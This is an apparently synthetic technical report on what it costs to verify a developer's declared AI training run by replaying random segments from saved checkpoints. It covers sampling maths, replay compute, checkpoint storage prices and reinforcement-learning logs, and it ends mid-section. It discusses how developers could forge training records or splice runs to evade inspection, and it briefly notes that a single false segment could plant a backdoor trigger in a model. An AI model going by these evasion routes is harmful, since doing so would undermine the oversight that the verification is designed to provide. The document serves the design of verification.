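# What it costs to check a declared AI training run by replaying samples of it

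## What is replayed, and what the cost is measured against

Sampled replay is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model during training. Later, an inspector picks a few stretches of the training at random, reruns them from the saved copies, and checks whether the results match the developer's records. A government might use this check to enforce a limit on how much computing goes into a model or on what data a company may train it on. Two rival governments might want it before either agrees to limit its own AI training. The method is attractive because the inspector repeats only a small part of the work. How small that part is, and what else the two parties have to pay for, will largely determine whether anyone agrees to the check.

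### Steps, checkpoints and segments

A neural network's weights are a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts in steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of data, measures how badly the current model predicts it, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error (the gradient), and moves all the weights a little that way. The next step starts from the new weights. Replay is possible because earlier steps affect a step only through the state that the previous step left behind. With the state at step 500,000 and the data for the next thousand steps, an inspector can compute the state at step 501,000 without rerunning the first 500,000 steps.

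That state includes more than the weights. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps running averages for every weight. The state also includes the random-number generator's state and the run's position in its data. Recording that position exactly can take several pieces of information. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay any step of its training. To resume its data stream exactly, the training run saves the number of documents consumed from each source, a count of passes through each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and the text left over from the last training window. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and all this other state.

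A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints that the developer keeps. A run of N steps with L steps per segment has K = N/L segments. OPEN-1B's developers published a checkpoint every 100 steps. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which a committee re-runs parts of a provider's training. In this scheme, the recorded end of each segment is also the recorded start of the next, so the provider can't supply a convenient end for one segment and a different convenient start for the one after it.

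### Commit, draw, restore, re-run, compare

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, set out the procedure about as clearly as anyone has. Theirs is a system for scientists to check each other's training runs, and they tested it only on models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the procedure carries over to large runs better than the measured costs do. It goes like this:

1. During training the developer saves checkpoints and a list of the data that each step used, and hands over a commitment to them. This is a short cryptographic hash that gives away nothing about the records but would stop matching if the developer altered them. Nguyen and colleagues fold all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single hash, using a tree structure that later lets the developer prove that a particular checkpoint was among them.
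2. Only then does the inspector draw k of the K segments, each equally likely. The draw uses randomness that did not exist at the time of the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. A developer who knew the draw beforehand could train those segments honestly and make up the rest.
3. The developer opens the records for the drawn segments. The inspector checks them against the commitment and restores the starting checkpoint.
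4. The inspector re-runs the L steps on the same data in the same order.
5. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

A replay rarely matches exactly, even when everyone is honest, because chips round their arithmetic and the order of the additions can vary. The inspector therefore accepts any difference below a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the training is bitwise reproducible (it gives the same bits every time), the inspector can compare two hashes instead.

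The replayed fraction, k/K, is the share of all training steps that the inspector re-runs. It is only one part of the total cost of the check.

### From ownership disputes to treaties

The idea of checking training by replaying parts of it comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it for two other uses. The owner of a stolen model could support their claim by producing a record of the training, which the thief could not do. Someone who farmed out training to strangers' computers could also check the results. The record holds the weights at regular intervals, the indices and hashes of the data points, and the training settings. The checker re-runs parts of the training and accepts results that match the record within a tolerance.

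However, their algorithm re-runs the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, rather than a random sample. They reasoned that honest changes tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts would produce large ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers found ways to forge records that pass this check using less computation than honest training.

Jia and colleagues also require that checking take no more compute, on average, than training. That may be good enough for a dispute over one stolen model, but it is a weak standard for routine inspection of a very large run, because a check could double the total compute and still meet it.

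*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) extends the method to domestic and international rules on AI. The opponent here is harder because a developer that broke a rule really did train a model, has the true record to work from, and might spend more on forging a different one than the original run cost. Shavit gives three reasons the inspector can't just repeat the entire run: it would take as much computing as the original, small rounding differences would add up until even an honest repetition no longer matched the record, and the developer would not want to reveal its data and weights. Replaying short segments limits the computing and the drift. To address secrecy, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both parties accept and that has no outside connection. The developer brings the records to the cluster, the replay happens there, and only the verdict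 comes out.

Others have since included replay in their plans for verifying agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that the inspector re-run part of the declared work and the developer then show that its remaining chip time would not be enough for a forbidden run. They call the shared, trusted computing this needs "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists segment replay among the options for verifying treaties.

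*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes re-running the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. According to the paper, a match shows that the declared training leads to the recorded results, but not that honest training was the only practical way to get such a record. For instance, someone could join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a random sample would probably miss it. The paper therefore adds a set of low-compute tests, run on every segment, to the replay.

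### An illustrative run

Costs are easier to follow when measured against a single training run. The run below is hypothetical, with round numbers and a plausible size.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | dense, 1 trillion parameters |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) |
| Steps (N) | 1 million, of 20 million tokens each |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip | 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40% of it in use |
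| Chip time | about 83 million chip-hours |
| Duration | 100 days on some 34,700 chips |
| Price | about $167 million at $2 per chip-hour |
| Starting plan for checkpoints | one every 1,000 steps, so K = 1,000 segments |

"Dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. Training such a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens require 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip running at 40% of its rated speed does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 83 million chip-hours. One segment is a thousandth of the run, or 83,000 chip-hours, which costs about $167,000 and would occupy the full cluster for 2.4 hours.

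The 40% is a reasonable guess for a well-connected cluster. Donaghy and colleagues measured 40.5% for ordinary training software on one machine with eight H100s, the NVIDIA chip whose speed the table uses. On six machines joined by a slow network, the figure fell to 26.6%. At that rate, the illustrative run would need 125 million chip-hours.

The $2 rate is low for 2026. In mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 the run costs about $228 million. Using $2 makes little difference to the overhead as a share of the run's cost, because chip time appears in both the cost of checking and the cost of the run, so its price cancels out. The exception is anything the parties buy separately, such as disks. Those items look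 about 37% bigger relative to a $167 million run than to a $228 million one, so the low rate tends to overstate the overhead.

Shavit's 2023 projection of future needs included a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations for a model of 1 trillion parameters. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, perhaps several times bigger, but the leading developers mostly don't publish the figures. It seems safest to treat the illustrative run as large and somewhat behind the frontier. The replayed fraction doesn't depend on the run's size, since ten segments out of a thousand are 1% of any run.

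### What counts as a cost of checking

Overhead is the extra cost of verification divided by the cost of the declared run, which is the training run as the developer describes it to the inspector. Developers already save checkpoints so they can recover from crashes, so overhead should include only the additional checkpoints saved for verification. Jia and colleagues count storage this way, using as their baseline a developer who already saves one checkpoint per pass through the data.

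Shavit treats the trusted cluster as an upfront cost and names three running costs: pausing training to save records, storing them, and computing the replay. A full count should also include slower training, because software that gives reproducible results is often slower.

| Cost | Who bears it at first | What it is paid on |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the drawn segments | Inspector | The sample |
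| Storing checkpoints, data and logs | Developer | The whole run |
| Time lost to saving and logging | Developer | The whole run |
| Slower, reproducible training | Developer; the inspector too, during replay | The whole run, then the sample again |
| Chips for the trusted cluster | Inspector | The sample, plus any time the chips stand idle |

The middle column includes the words "at first" because a government could pass its bill on to the developer. The split for the cluster follows from the need for trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspector provides, secures and operates the machines, while the developer monitors what information leaves them.

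The last column matters more for the total. Storage covers the whole run because the developer can't know during training which segments the inspector will draw. Overhead on the whole run stays the same however few segments the inspector replays. A 1% slowdown of the illustrative run adds 833,000 chip-hours, as much as replaying ten segments.

Published slowdowns are much larger than 1%. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the developer compute a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, so that replay is needed only occasionally. For a model of 2 billion parameters, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. If a 19% slowdown carried over to the illustrative run, it would add as much computing time as replaying 190 of the 1,000 segments. Training OPEN-1B took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimized software,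 and the extra computing time would be enough to replay every segment four times. Its makers wanted exact agreement across very different hardware, including Apple laptops, but an inspector with the same chips as the developer may not need anything so strict.

The cost also depends on whether preparation is included. Nguyen and colleagues put their total at 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining, but most of that is for a reference run that the inspector trains to calibrate the tests. The replay itself took under 1.5 seconds per submission.

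### The choice of denominator

The same bill can look large or small depending on what it is a share of. Suppose that checking the illustrative run costs 1% of it, or 833,000 chip-hours. That run is pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Afterwards developers usually train further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. If this used half as much computing again, the 1% would become 0.67% of the combined run. A developer also spends computing on experiments and abandoned attempts. If pre-training were a fifth of everything it computed, the same bill would be 0.2%. (The half and the fifth are made up for the arithmetic.)

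The smaller percentages are fair only if the additional computing needs no checking, and under a serious agreement it probably would need it. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors find fragments of weights on the chips they examine, but they can't tell from a fragment alone whether it came from a huge run or a tiny one, so the developer has to keep records for small runs too. Shavit expects the running costs to grow in proportion to all the developer's computing. If so, counting the additional computing raises the cost of checking as well as the total it is measured against.

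Reinforcement learning may take more computing to check, per chip-hour of training, than pre-training. The model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. The inspector must either generate the answers again, which takes more computing, or accept the recorded answers without checking that the model produced them.

For the illustrative run, overhead is measured as a percentage of pre-training compute alone, about 83 million chip-hours. This can be calculated from the number of parameters and tokens, without guessing how much compute a company uses for experiments. Including unchecked compute would also make the percentage look smaller. An overhead of 1% is 833,000 chip-hours, or $1.67 million.

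## Counting the compute of re-executed segments

To replay a segment, the inspector repeats the developer's computation. One segment of the illustrative run took the developer 83,000 chip-hours, and it takes the inspector the same number on the same chips at the same speed. As a first estimate, replaying k of the K segments therefore takes k/K of the declared run's compute. Repeat runs, slower software and loading each checkpoint all change that figure, and preparing for the check can take more compute than the replay itself.

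### How many segments to draw

The right k depends on how much cheating the check should catch, and how reliably. Suppose a developer skipped some of the training and made up the records for 10% of the segments. Each draw then has a 90% chance of landing on an honest segment, and the chance that all of 29 draws do so is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

An inspector who replays 29 segments will therefore catch this developer about 95% of the time, assuming a made-up segment always fails the replay. Nguyen and colleagues get the same number.

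The size of the run appears nowhere in that calculation, much as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. What does change is how much of the run 29 segments amount to. The illustrative run could be cut up in several ways:

| Segments (K) | Steps per segment | Cost of replaying 29 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 29% | 24 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 2.4 million |
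| 10,000 | 100 | 0.29% | 240,000 |

With the starting plan of 1,000 segments, the replay takes about 2.4 million chip-hours and costs about $4.8 million. Cutting the run into 10,000 segments reduces both figures to a tenth, but the developer then has to keep ten times as many checkpoints. The best segment length therefore depends on the number of checkpoints as well as the replay compute.

(The multiplication slightly overstates k when there are few segments, because the inspector never draws the same one twice. Out of 100 segments, 25 draws are enough. Out of 1,000, it takes the full 29.)

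How a developer divides up its runs determines whether the compute needed for replay grows with the developer's total compute, as Shavit expects. If every run has 1,000 segments, checking a run ten times bigger takes ten times as much compute. If every segment instead contains 83,000 chip-hours, the bigger run has 10,000 segments, but the inspector still replays only 29 of them, which takes the same compute as before. Replay compute does add up across separate runs, because an inspector who wants the same assurance about each of ten runs has to replay 29 segments from each.

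### Repeats, slowdowns and fixed costs

A fuller formula is

replay overhead = r × (k/K) × d + r × k × F/C

where

- r is the number of times that someone replays each drawn segment;
- d is the chip-hours that a replayed step takes, divided by the chip-hours that a step took in the declared run;
- F is the fixed cost of each replay in chip-hours, for loading the checkpoint and data, checking hashes and warming up the software;
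- C is the cost of the declared run in chip-hours.

**Repeats.** Two rival governments might each insist on doing their own replay, which makes r equal to 2 and raises the illustrative run's overhead from 2.9% to 5.8%. In *OVIG*, a committee of five replays every drawn segment and decides by majority vote. For a modelled run of a million steps, replaying 5% of the steps in segments of 2,000 adds 14.3% to the training compute. Five replays would add 25% if a replayed step took as much compute as a training step, so the paper must count a replayed step as taking less. It would take less compute to have one inspector replay every drawn segment and call in the others only after a mismatch. That would protect an honest developer from a false accusation, but not guard against an inspector who passes a dishonest developer's run.

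**Slowdowns.** The inspector may have to use slower software to make the results match. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured slowdowns of 13% to 50% from making the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model exactly repeatable. Slowdowns of that size would raise the 2.9% to between 3.3% and 4.3%. The fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B would raise it to 14.5%.

Replay can also take fewer chip-hours than the original run. A big cluster spends some of its time passing numbers between machines, and an inspector with fewer machines spends less. When Donaghy and colleagues tested their reproducible software, the same training step took about 14% fewer chip-hours on one machine than on six. Their audit program runs on a single device, which does each original chip's share of the work in turn. This takes much longer, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. A model with a trillion parameters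 is harder to fit on a few chips, and if the inspector has to keep moving weights in and out of slower memory, d could easily exceed 1.

**Fixed time per segment.** The committee times in *OVIG* closely fit the formula, with about 24 seconds for each segment, whatever its length, plus 0.32 seconds for each replayed step. Opening a segment therefore takes as long as replaying about 75 steps. The committee needs 4.6 hours to replay 50,000 steps in segments of 2,000, where the fixed time adds little, but 337 hours in segments of a single step, where it spends nearly all of that time loading and checking.

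Xia and colleagues found a much smaller fixed overhead. Restoring a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds to replay a step. However, their checkpoints were tiny because they were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An inspector of a full training run has to load the full checkpoint.

For the illustrative run, suppose that loading and checking a segment uses 3,470 chips, a tenth of the developer's cluster, for ten minutes (the ten minutes is a guess). That's about 580 chip-hours per segment, or 17,000 for all 29, which adds 0.02% of the run's compute. If each segment were ten steps long and took 833 chip-hours to replay, the same ten minutes would add about 70% to the replay compute.

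An inspector can also repeat work unintentionally. Xia and colleagues draw individual steps instead of whole segments. To check one step, their program replays everything from the last checkpoint, and sometimes the stretch before that as well. In a test on a 100-step run, it checked eight steps before it found a false record and stopped. Those checks covered 16 different steps, or 16% of the run, but the program replayed 34 steps in total because it went over some stretches several times. The check took 145 seconds, about 40% of the 363 seconds that training took, although another program was sharing the chip at the time. An inspector can avoid this repetition by drawing whole segments, each at most once.

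### What SciCheck caught and what it cost

Nguyen and colleagues published enough timings to compare the formula with a working system. They trained small networks for three tasks: picking out signals in particle-physics data, telling cats from dogs, and compressing and rebuilding images of handwritten digits. For each task, they used networks of three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

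Their check has two layers. In the first, the inspector trains a reference model under the same declared settings, records statistics about its gradients at every step, and uses them to judge whether the submitted run looks normal. In the second, the inspector replays ten segments of 50 steps each, which is between 1.5% and 12% of all the steps, depending on the run's length.

To see what cheating this would catch, the researchers reversed the sign of some gradient entries, corrupted some of the training data, or stopped training early and made up the rest of the record. They did each of these at three strengths (10%, 30% and 50%). The main experiment included 1,620 honest and dishonest runs.

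SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. These are easy cases for replay, since the tampering affects every segment and any draw will expose it. Made-up records were harder:

| Share of the run made up | Dishonest runs that should pass ten draws | Dishonest runs that SciCheck accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | none |

The middle column uses the same formula with ten draws instead of 29 (0.9¹⁰ is 0.35). SciCheck rejected no honest runs of the physics and digits networks, but it rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of the cats-and-dogs network. Its F1 scores on the three networks were 0.966, 0.976 and 0.906. F1 combines missed cheats and false alarms into one score, which is 1 for a perfect check. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

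The cats-and-dogs network had the most misses. Of 45 runs with 10% made up, 22 passed the replay. In 21 of those, the inspector happened to draw only honest segments. In the other, the inspector drew a bad segment, in which training had stopped after 35 of the 50 steps, but the replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by only 0.58 of the distance they had moved, which was within the tolerance of 0.65. So k = 29 is enough only if the tolerance is tight enough for the inspector to recognise a bad segment.

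The costs below are for the networks of about 300,000 parameters, on one H100:

| Network | Retraining | Share of steps replayed | Replay | Replay as a share of retraining | Whole verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 24.8 s | 1.5% | 0.38 s | 1.5% | 51.6 s |
| Cats and dogs | 7.0 s | 12% | 0.88 s | 13% | 12.0 s |
| Digits | 6.2 s | 5% | 0.34 s | 5.5% | 14.6 s |

The replay used almost exactly as much compute as k/K predicts. But the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as a retraining, because the reference model needs a full training run of its own. The replay accounts for 1% to 7% of the verification time in the table.

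The compute-intensive layer of the check also did little to improve the results. Replay alone was as accurate as the full check on two of the networks and slightly more accurate on the third. The inspector also replayed parts of the reference model's training to find out how large honest differences can be, and set the tolerance accordingly, but this may not require a complete training run.

So the formula needs one more term, S/C, where S is the compute for everything the inspector does once, before replaying anything. For the illustrative run, a SciCheck-style reference model would take about 83 million chip-hours, compared with 2.4 million for the replay, and nobody would agree to that. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

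Calibration can take less compute. *OVIG* suggests training honestly for about five segments and replaying them on each type of chip that an inspector might use. For the illustrative run, training five segments and replaying them on one type of chip would take 833,000 chip-hours. That is 1% of the run and a third of the compute for the check's own replay. Each additional type of chip would add another 0.5% of the run. *OVIG* leaves calibration out of its 14.3% overhead on the grounds that it is done only once. That seems fair if inspectors can reuse the result for many runs, but less so if every large run needs its own calibration.

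It's hard to know how much of SciCheck's results carry over to large models. The illustrative model has two million times as many parameters as the largest network tested. Replaying a segment took at most about 0.14 seconds on one chip, so the experiments can't show what happens when an inspector has to load an enormous checkpoint or coordinate thousands of chips. The cheating was also crude. For each skipped segment, the researchers submitted the same checkpoint as its start and end, so any replay that changed the weights would expose the cheating. A more careful forger might produce segments that sometimes pass, and then 29 draws would be too few.

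SciCheck's design has the inspector draw segments after each pass through the data, so that the scientist can delete the other checkpoints. But if the number of draws is fixed at ten, a scientist who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability. The average compute stays the same, but the inspector no longer knows the exact amount in advance. With a probability of 2.9% per segment, the inspector of the illustrative run would replay 29 segments on average, and usually between 19 and 39.

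### When a single segment matters

Twenty-nine draws work because the developer in the example faked a tenth of the run. With fewer bad segments, the number of draws climbs quickly. For the illustrative run, with 1,000 segments and a 95% chance of catching at least one bad one:

| Bad segments | Segments to replay | Replay overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 258 | 26% |
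| 1 | 950 | 95% |

In the last row, the chance of catching the developer equals the fraction of segments replayed. An inspector who replays 29 of the 1,000 segments has a 2.9% chance of drawing the bad one, and would have to replay the entire run to be certain. Shorter segments don't reduce the compute needed, because replaying 95% of 10,000 short segments takes as much compute as replaying 95% of 1,000 long ones.

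Replaying the rest of the run won't expose the developer either. Every replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, and the checkpoints after the bad segment already contain the change. As Xia and colleagues point out, the later steps can all be correct continuations of a corrupted state.

One segment can be enough to do harm. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, with only a few data points. A developer could also use a single false segment to hide weeks of training, by presenting the resulting model as the outcome of an ordinary 1,000 steps. The weights would probably have moved suspiciously far in that segment, which Baker and colleagues' low-compute tests on every segment might detect.

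Donaghy and colleagues propose replaying the whole run and dividing the work among many volunteers who each check individual steps. The total compute is still that of the original run, and it is higher if the volunteers don't coordinate. If they picked at random from 1,000 segments, they would need about 7,500 replays on average to cover every one, or about 7.5 times the compute of the original run.

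Xia and colleagues have the inspector rank the steps by how unusual the reported losses and weight changes look, and make most of the draws from the top 15%. When the cheat quadrupled the learning rate at certain steps, this cut the time for a check by 49% in one test and 67% in another, compared with purely random draws. When the cheat skipped updates, the ranking pointed to the wrong steps and the check took 38% longer than with random draws. These comparisons are optimistic because the researchers used their knowledge of where they had tampered to work out how many draws were needed. A cheat could also mislead the ranking by reporting smoother numbers. In a 200-step run with five bad steps, that raised the number of draws needed for a 90% chance of hitting one to 92, compared with 74 for random draws.

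A low chance of detection may also be acceptable if the penalty is high enough. In *OVIG*, the company doing the training puts down a deposit, which it loses if it fails the check. For the small fine-tuning job in the paper, the deposit has to be about $181 to make cheating unprofitable if the committee replays 15% of the run, and about $2,436 if it replays only 1%. A deposit makes sense for a contractor that might cut corners to save money, but it's less convincing for a government, which might value one successful violation more than any deposit it could be asked to put down.

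## Storing and moving checkpoints, data batches and logs

An inspector can replay a segment only if the developer still has the checkpoint it starts from, so the developer has to keep every checkpoint until the draw. In the illustrative run, that includes more than 900 checkpoints that nobody will open.

### The size of a checkpoint

Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. For every parameter, Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the parameter and its two averages take four bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same figure. The random-number state and the position in the data add almost nothing to the size of a checkpoint.

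Many training programs also keep a 16-bit copy of the weights, because chips multiply shorter numbers faster. Saving that copy brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, the figure used in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025), a study from the storage vendor VAST Data. An inspector doesn't need the copy, since the replay program can recreate it by rounding the 32-bit weights.

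The illustrative model has a trillion parameters, so at 12 bytes per parameter each checkpoint takes 12 TB and all 1,000 take 12 petabytes (PB). At 14 bytes per parameter, they would take 14 PB.

A checkpoint's size depends on the number of parameters, while the cost of the run also depends on the number of tokens. Developers tend to increase both together, and Epoch AI assumes that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On that assumption, a run with ten times the compute of the illustrative run would have about three times the parameters. A thousand checkpoints would then make up about a third as large a share of the run's cost.

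Storage takes up a larger share of the run's cost for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the illustrative model used a tenth of its parameters per token, training would take about a tenth of the compute, but the checkpoints would be just as big. Storage would then be about ten times as large a share of the run's cost.

### What 12 petabytes cost in 2026

Suppose storage costs $20 per TB-month and the developer keeps each checkpoint for six months on average. The bill is

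12,000 TB × $20 × 6 = $1.44 million

or about 0.9% of the $167 million run. The same money would pay for 720,000 chip-hours, enough to replay between eight and nine segments. (If the run cost $2.74 per chip-hour instead of $2, storage would come to 0.6%.)

The $20 figure may now be too low. Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that AI data centres have bought so much storage that the prices of hard drives and solid-state drives have doubled. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives steeper increases, based on figures from VDURA, a storage vendor. Between the third quarter of 2025 and August 2026, the price of a 30 TB hard drive rose from $495 to $1,216, and that of a solid-state drive of the same size rose from about $3,460 to $22,600.

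The big cloud companies' standard rates are still close to $20 per TB-month, though. Toor, of the storage vendor Cloudian, lists Amazon's 2026 rate as $21 for volumes above 500 TB. nOps, which sells cost-management tools, gives $20 for Google in *Google Cloud Storage Pricing 2026*. Some smaller providers charge much less, even after raising their prices in 2026. *The Storage Squeeze* (Vervaet, 2026), a blog post from another storage vendor, lists Wasabi at $7.99 and Backblaze at $6.95.

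| Where the checkpoints go | Price per TB-month | 12 PB for six months | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, standard | $21 | $1.5 million | 0.9% |
| Google, standard | $20 | $1.4 million | 0.9% |
| Wasabi | $7.99 | $575,000 | 0.3% |
| Backblaze | $6.95 | $500,000 | 0.3% |
| Cloud archive | about $1 | $72,000, plus retrieval | 0.04%, plus retrieval |

These prices could rise. Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that the storage company NetApp raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40% in the autumn. If cloud storage prices also rose by 40%, from $20 to $28, the illustrative bill would be $2 million, or 1.2% of the run's cost.

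A developer could also buy the disks. At VDURA's price, 400 hard drives of 30 TB each (12 PB in total) would cost about $490,000, before any servers, electricity or spare copies. The same capacity in solid-state drives would cost $9 million, or 5.4% of the run's cost, but checkpoints can be kept on the slower hard drives once training has moved past them. VDURA prices a complete 25 PB system that mixes both kinds of drive at $12.86 million, which scales down to about $6.2 million for 12 PB. If the system lasted five years, six months of use would cost $620,000.

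Availability may be a bigger problem than price. Seagate and Western Digital, two of the biggest hard-drive makers, have told investors that they have sold their entire output of data-centre drives through 2027. Tom's Hardware notes that buyers without a long-term contract have to pay the open-market price.

Archive storage suits verification well because the inspector will open few of the checkpoints. Rojas (2026), in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*, warns that retrieving data can cost 20 times as much as storing it for a month, which would be about $20 per TB. For each drawn segment, the inspector needs the whole starting checkpoint (12 TB) and the weights at the end (4 TB). For 29 segments that is 464 TB, which would add about $9,300 in retrieval costs. Storage and retrieval together come to about $81,000, or 0.05% of the cost of the run.

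Archives charge for a minimum storage period, even if the data is deleted sooner. AWS's price page, *Amazon S3*, lists a minimum of 180 days for the cheapest archive class, so a developer who deletes a checkpoint after a month still pays for six months.

Archive storage saves even more if a treaty requires records to be kept for years. Each additional year costs $2.9 million at $20 per TB-month, or 1.7% of the run's cost, but only $144,000 at the archive price of $1 per TB-month.

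Baker and colleagues also judge the storage overhead of verification to be small. It is small in the starting plan, but storage grows in proportion to the number of segments. Dividing the illustrative run into 10,000 segments would bring the checkpoints to 120 PB and the storage bill, at the $20 rate, to $14.4 million. That is 8.6% of the cost of the run, more than the shorter segments would save on replay.

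### The record of the data

The inspector also needs to know exactly which tokens went into each step. Each token is a number that refers to an entry in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 entries, and vocabularies often have more, so two bytes per token may be too few. At four bytes each, 20 trillion tokens take 80 TB, or 0.7% of the space the checkpoints need. Storing them for six months at $20 per TB-month costs $9,600. The data for one segment take 80 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

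The developer can store much less if it keeps the original dataset unchanged, because it then has to record only which pieces went into which step. If each piece is 8,000 tokens long, the run uses 2.5 billion of them, and an eight-byte index for each takes 20 GB in total. Nguyen and colleagues do this in SciCheck, where the scientist records the batch indices and the state of the random image changes (flips and crops) but not the images themselves.

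Ordinary training software may delete this record. *BatchWeave* (2026) describes a storage system that prepares training batches and deletes each one when no checkpoint still in use could need it. In a 1,010-step test, deletion kept the stored batches to 9.76 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), compared with 34.85 GiB without it. A developer that expects an inspection would have to switch the deletion off or keep enough information to rebuild the same batches. This takes little storage for a text model, but a model trained on video has far more raw data for each step, which could take up a large share of the storage.

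### Rollouts from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. For each problem in a fixed set, it makes several attempts, called rollouts, and a grader gives each one a score, called a reward. If the model can use tools, a rollout also contains the tools' output, such as search results or error messages from a program the model wrote.

An inspector can't rebuild a rollout from the problem set alone. The model samples each token partly at random, and even with the same random numbers, a tiny rounding difference can change a token, after which the rest of the rollout will differ too. Bitwise reproducible software would solve this for the text the model generates, but it can't recover a web page that has changed since the training run. The developer therefore has to log the rollouts, rewards and tool outputs during training.

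The developer should also log which version of the weights produced each rollout, because the program that generates rollouts often runs a few steps behind the one that trains on them. During a replay, the inspector recomputes the weights at every step of the segment and could use them to check a few rollouts. But rollouts used at the start of the segment may come from weights older than the segment's first checkpoint, and the developer may not have kept those weights.

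The text itself takes little space. Suppose the model generates 10 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning (a made-up figure). The log needs four bytes for each token and perhaps four more for the probability the model gave it, which many training methods use to update the weights. With both, the log takes 80 TB, the same size as the pre-training data.

Tool outputs are harder to estimate. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) measured logs from an AI agent that uses tools. On average, each agent run left an 11.2 KB trace and a 1.9 KB receipt that ties the agent's claims to the evidence. A billion such runs would take about 13 TB. However, the tasks were short, at around 17 seconds each. If the tasks in a training run produced logs a hundred times as long, a billion agent runs would need 1.3 PB, about a tenth of the space for the illustrative checkpoints.

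Logging also makes the inspector's work faster. In the same experiment, replaying a run from its log took 1.31 milliseconds, while doing the task again took 16.88 seconds. But the inspector has to take more on trust, because a complete and consistent log can still contain a search result that the developer invented.

For pre-training, one defence against forged records is to make the developer use the data in a random order that it didn't choose. Baker and colleagues point out that this can't work when the model generates the data during training. They suggest checking instead that the developer's method of generating data doesn't make forgery easy. Nobody seems to have estimated what this check would cost.

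### Ways to store less

#### Reusing crash-recovery checkpoints

The best interval between crash-recovery checkpoints depends on how often the chips fail. Epoch AI gives a simple formula for the share of time lost:

time lost = c/t + gλt/2

Here t is the time between saves, c is how long training stops for each save, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate of a single chip. Saving more often increases the first term but reduces the second, because a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ).

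Epoch AI takes its failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, the illustrative cluster of 34,700 chips would have a failure every 86 minutes. If the cluster's storage could write 2 TB per second, as Meta's could, saving a 12 TB checkpoint would take six seconds, and the best interval between checkpoints would be about four minutes. The developer would then save about 35 checkpoints during each 2.4-hour segment for its own purposes, and verification would require it to keep only one of them. Even with storage a tenth as fast, the best interval would be 13 minutes.

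Real runs also save checkpoints often enough. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a pre-training run on 504 GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) that saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days. In the main phase, saves were typically 2.23 hours apart, close to the 2.4 hours in the illustrative plan. Lockwood counted 85,000 checkpoints in 40 large runs, an average of more than 2,000 per run.

The extra cost is mostly for keeping checkpoints that the developer would otherwise delete. This holds only if the recovery checkpoints are complete and on lasting storage. Some developers write frequent checkpoints only to the drives inside each machine and copy them to shared storage less often. Others keep copies in the memory of neighbouring chips, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini models, according to Epoch AI. They would have to write a full checkpoint to disk at the end of each segment.

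#### Compression

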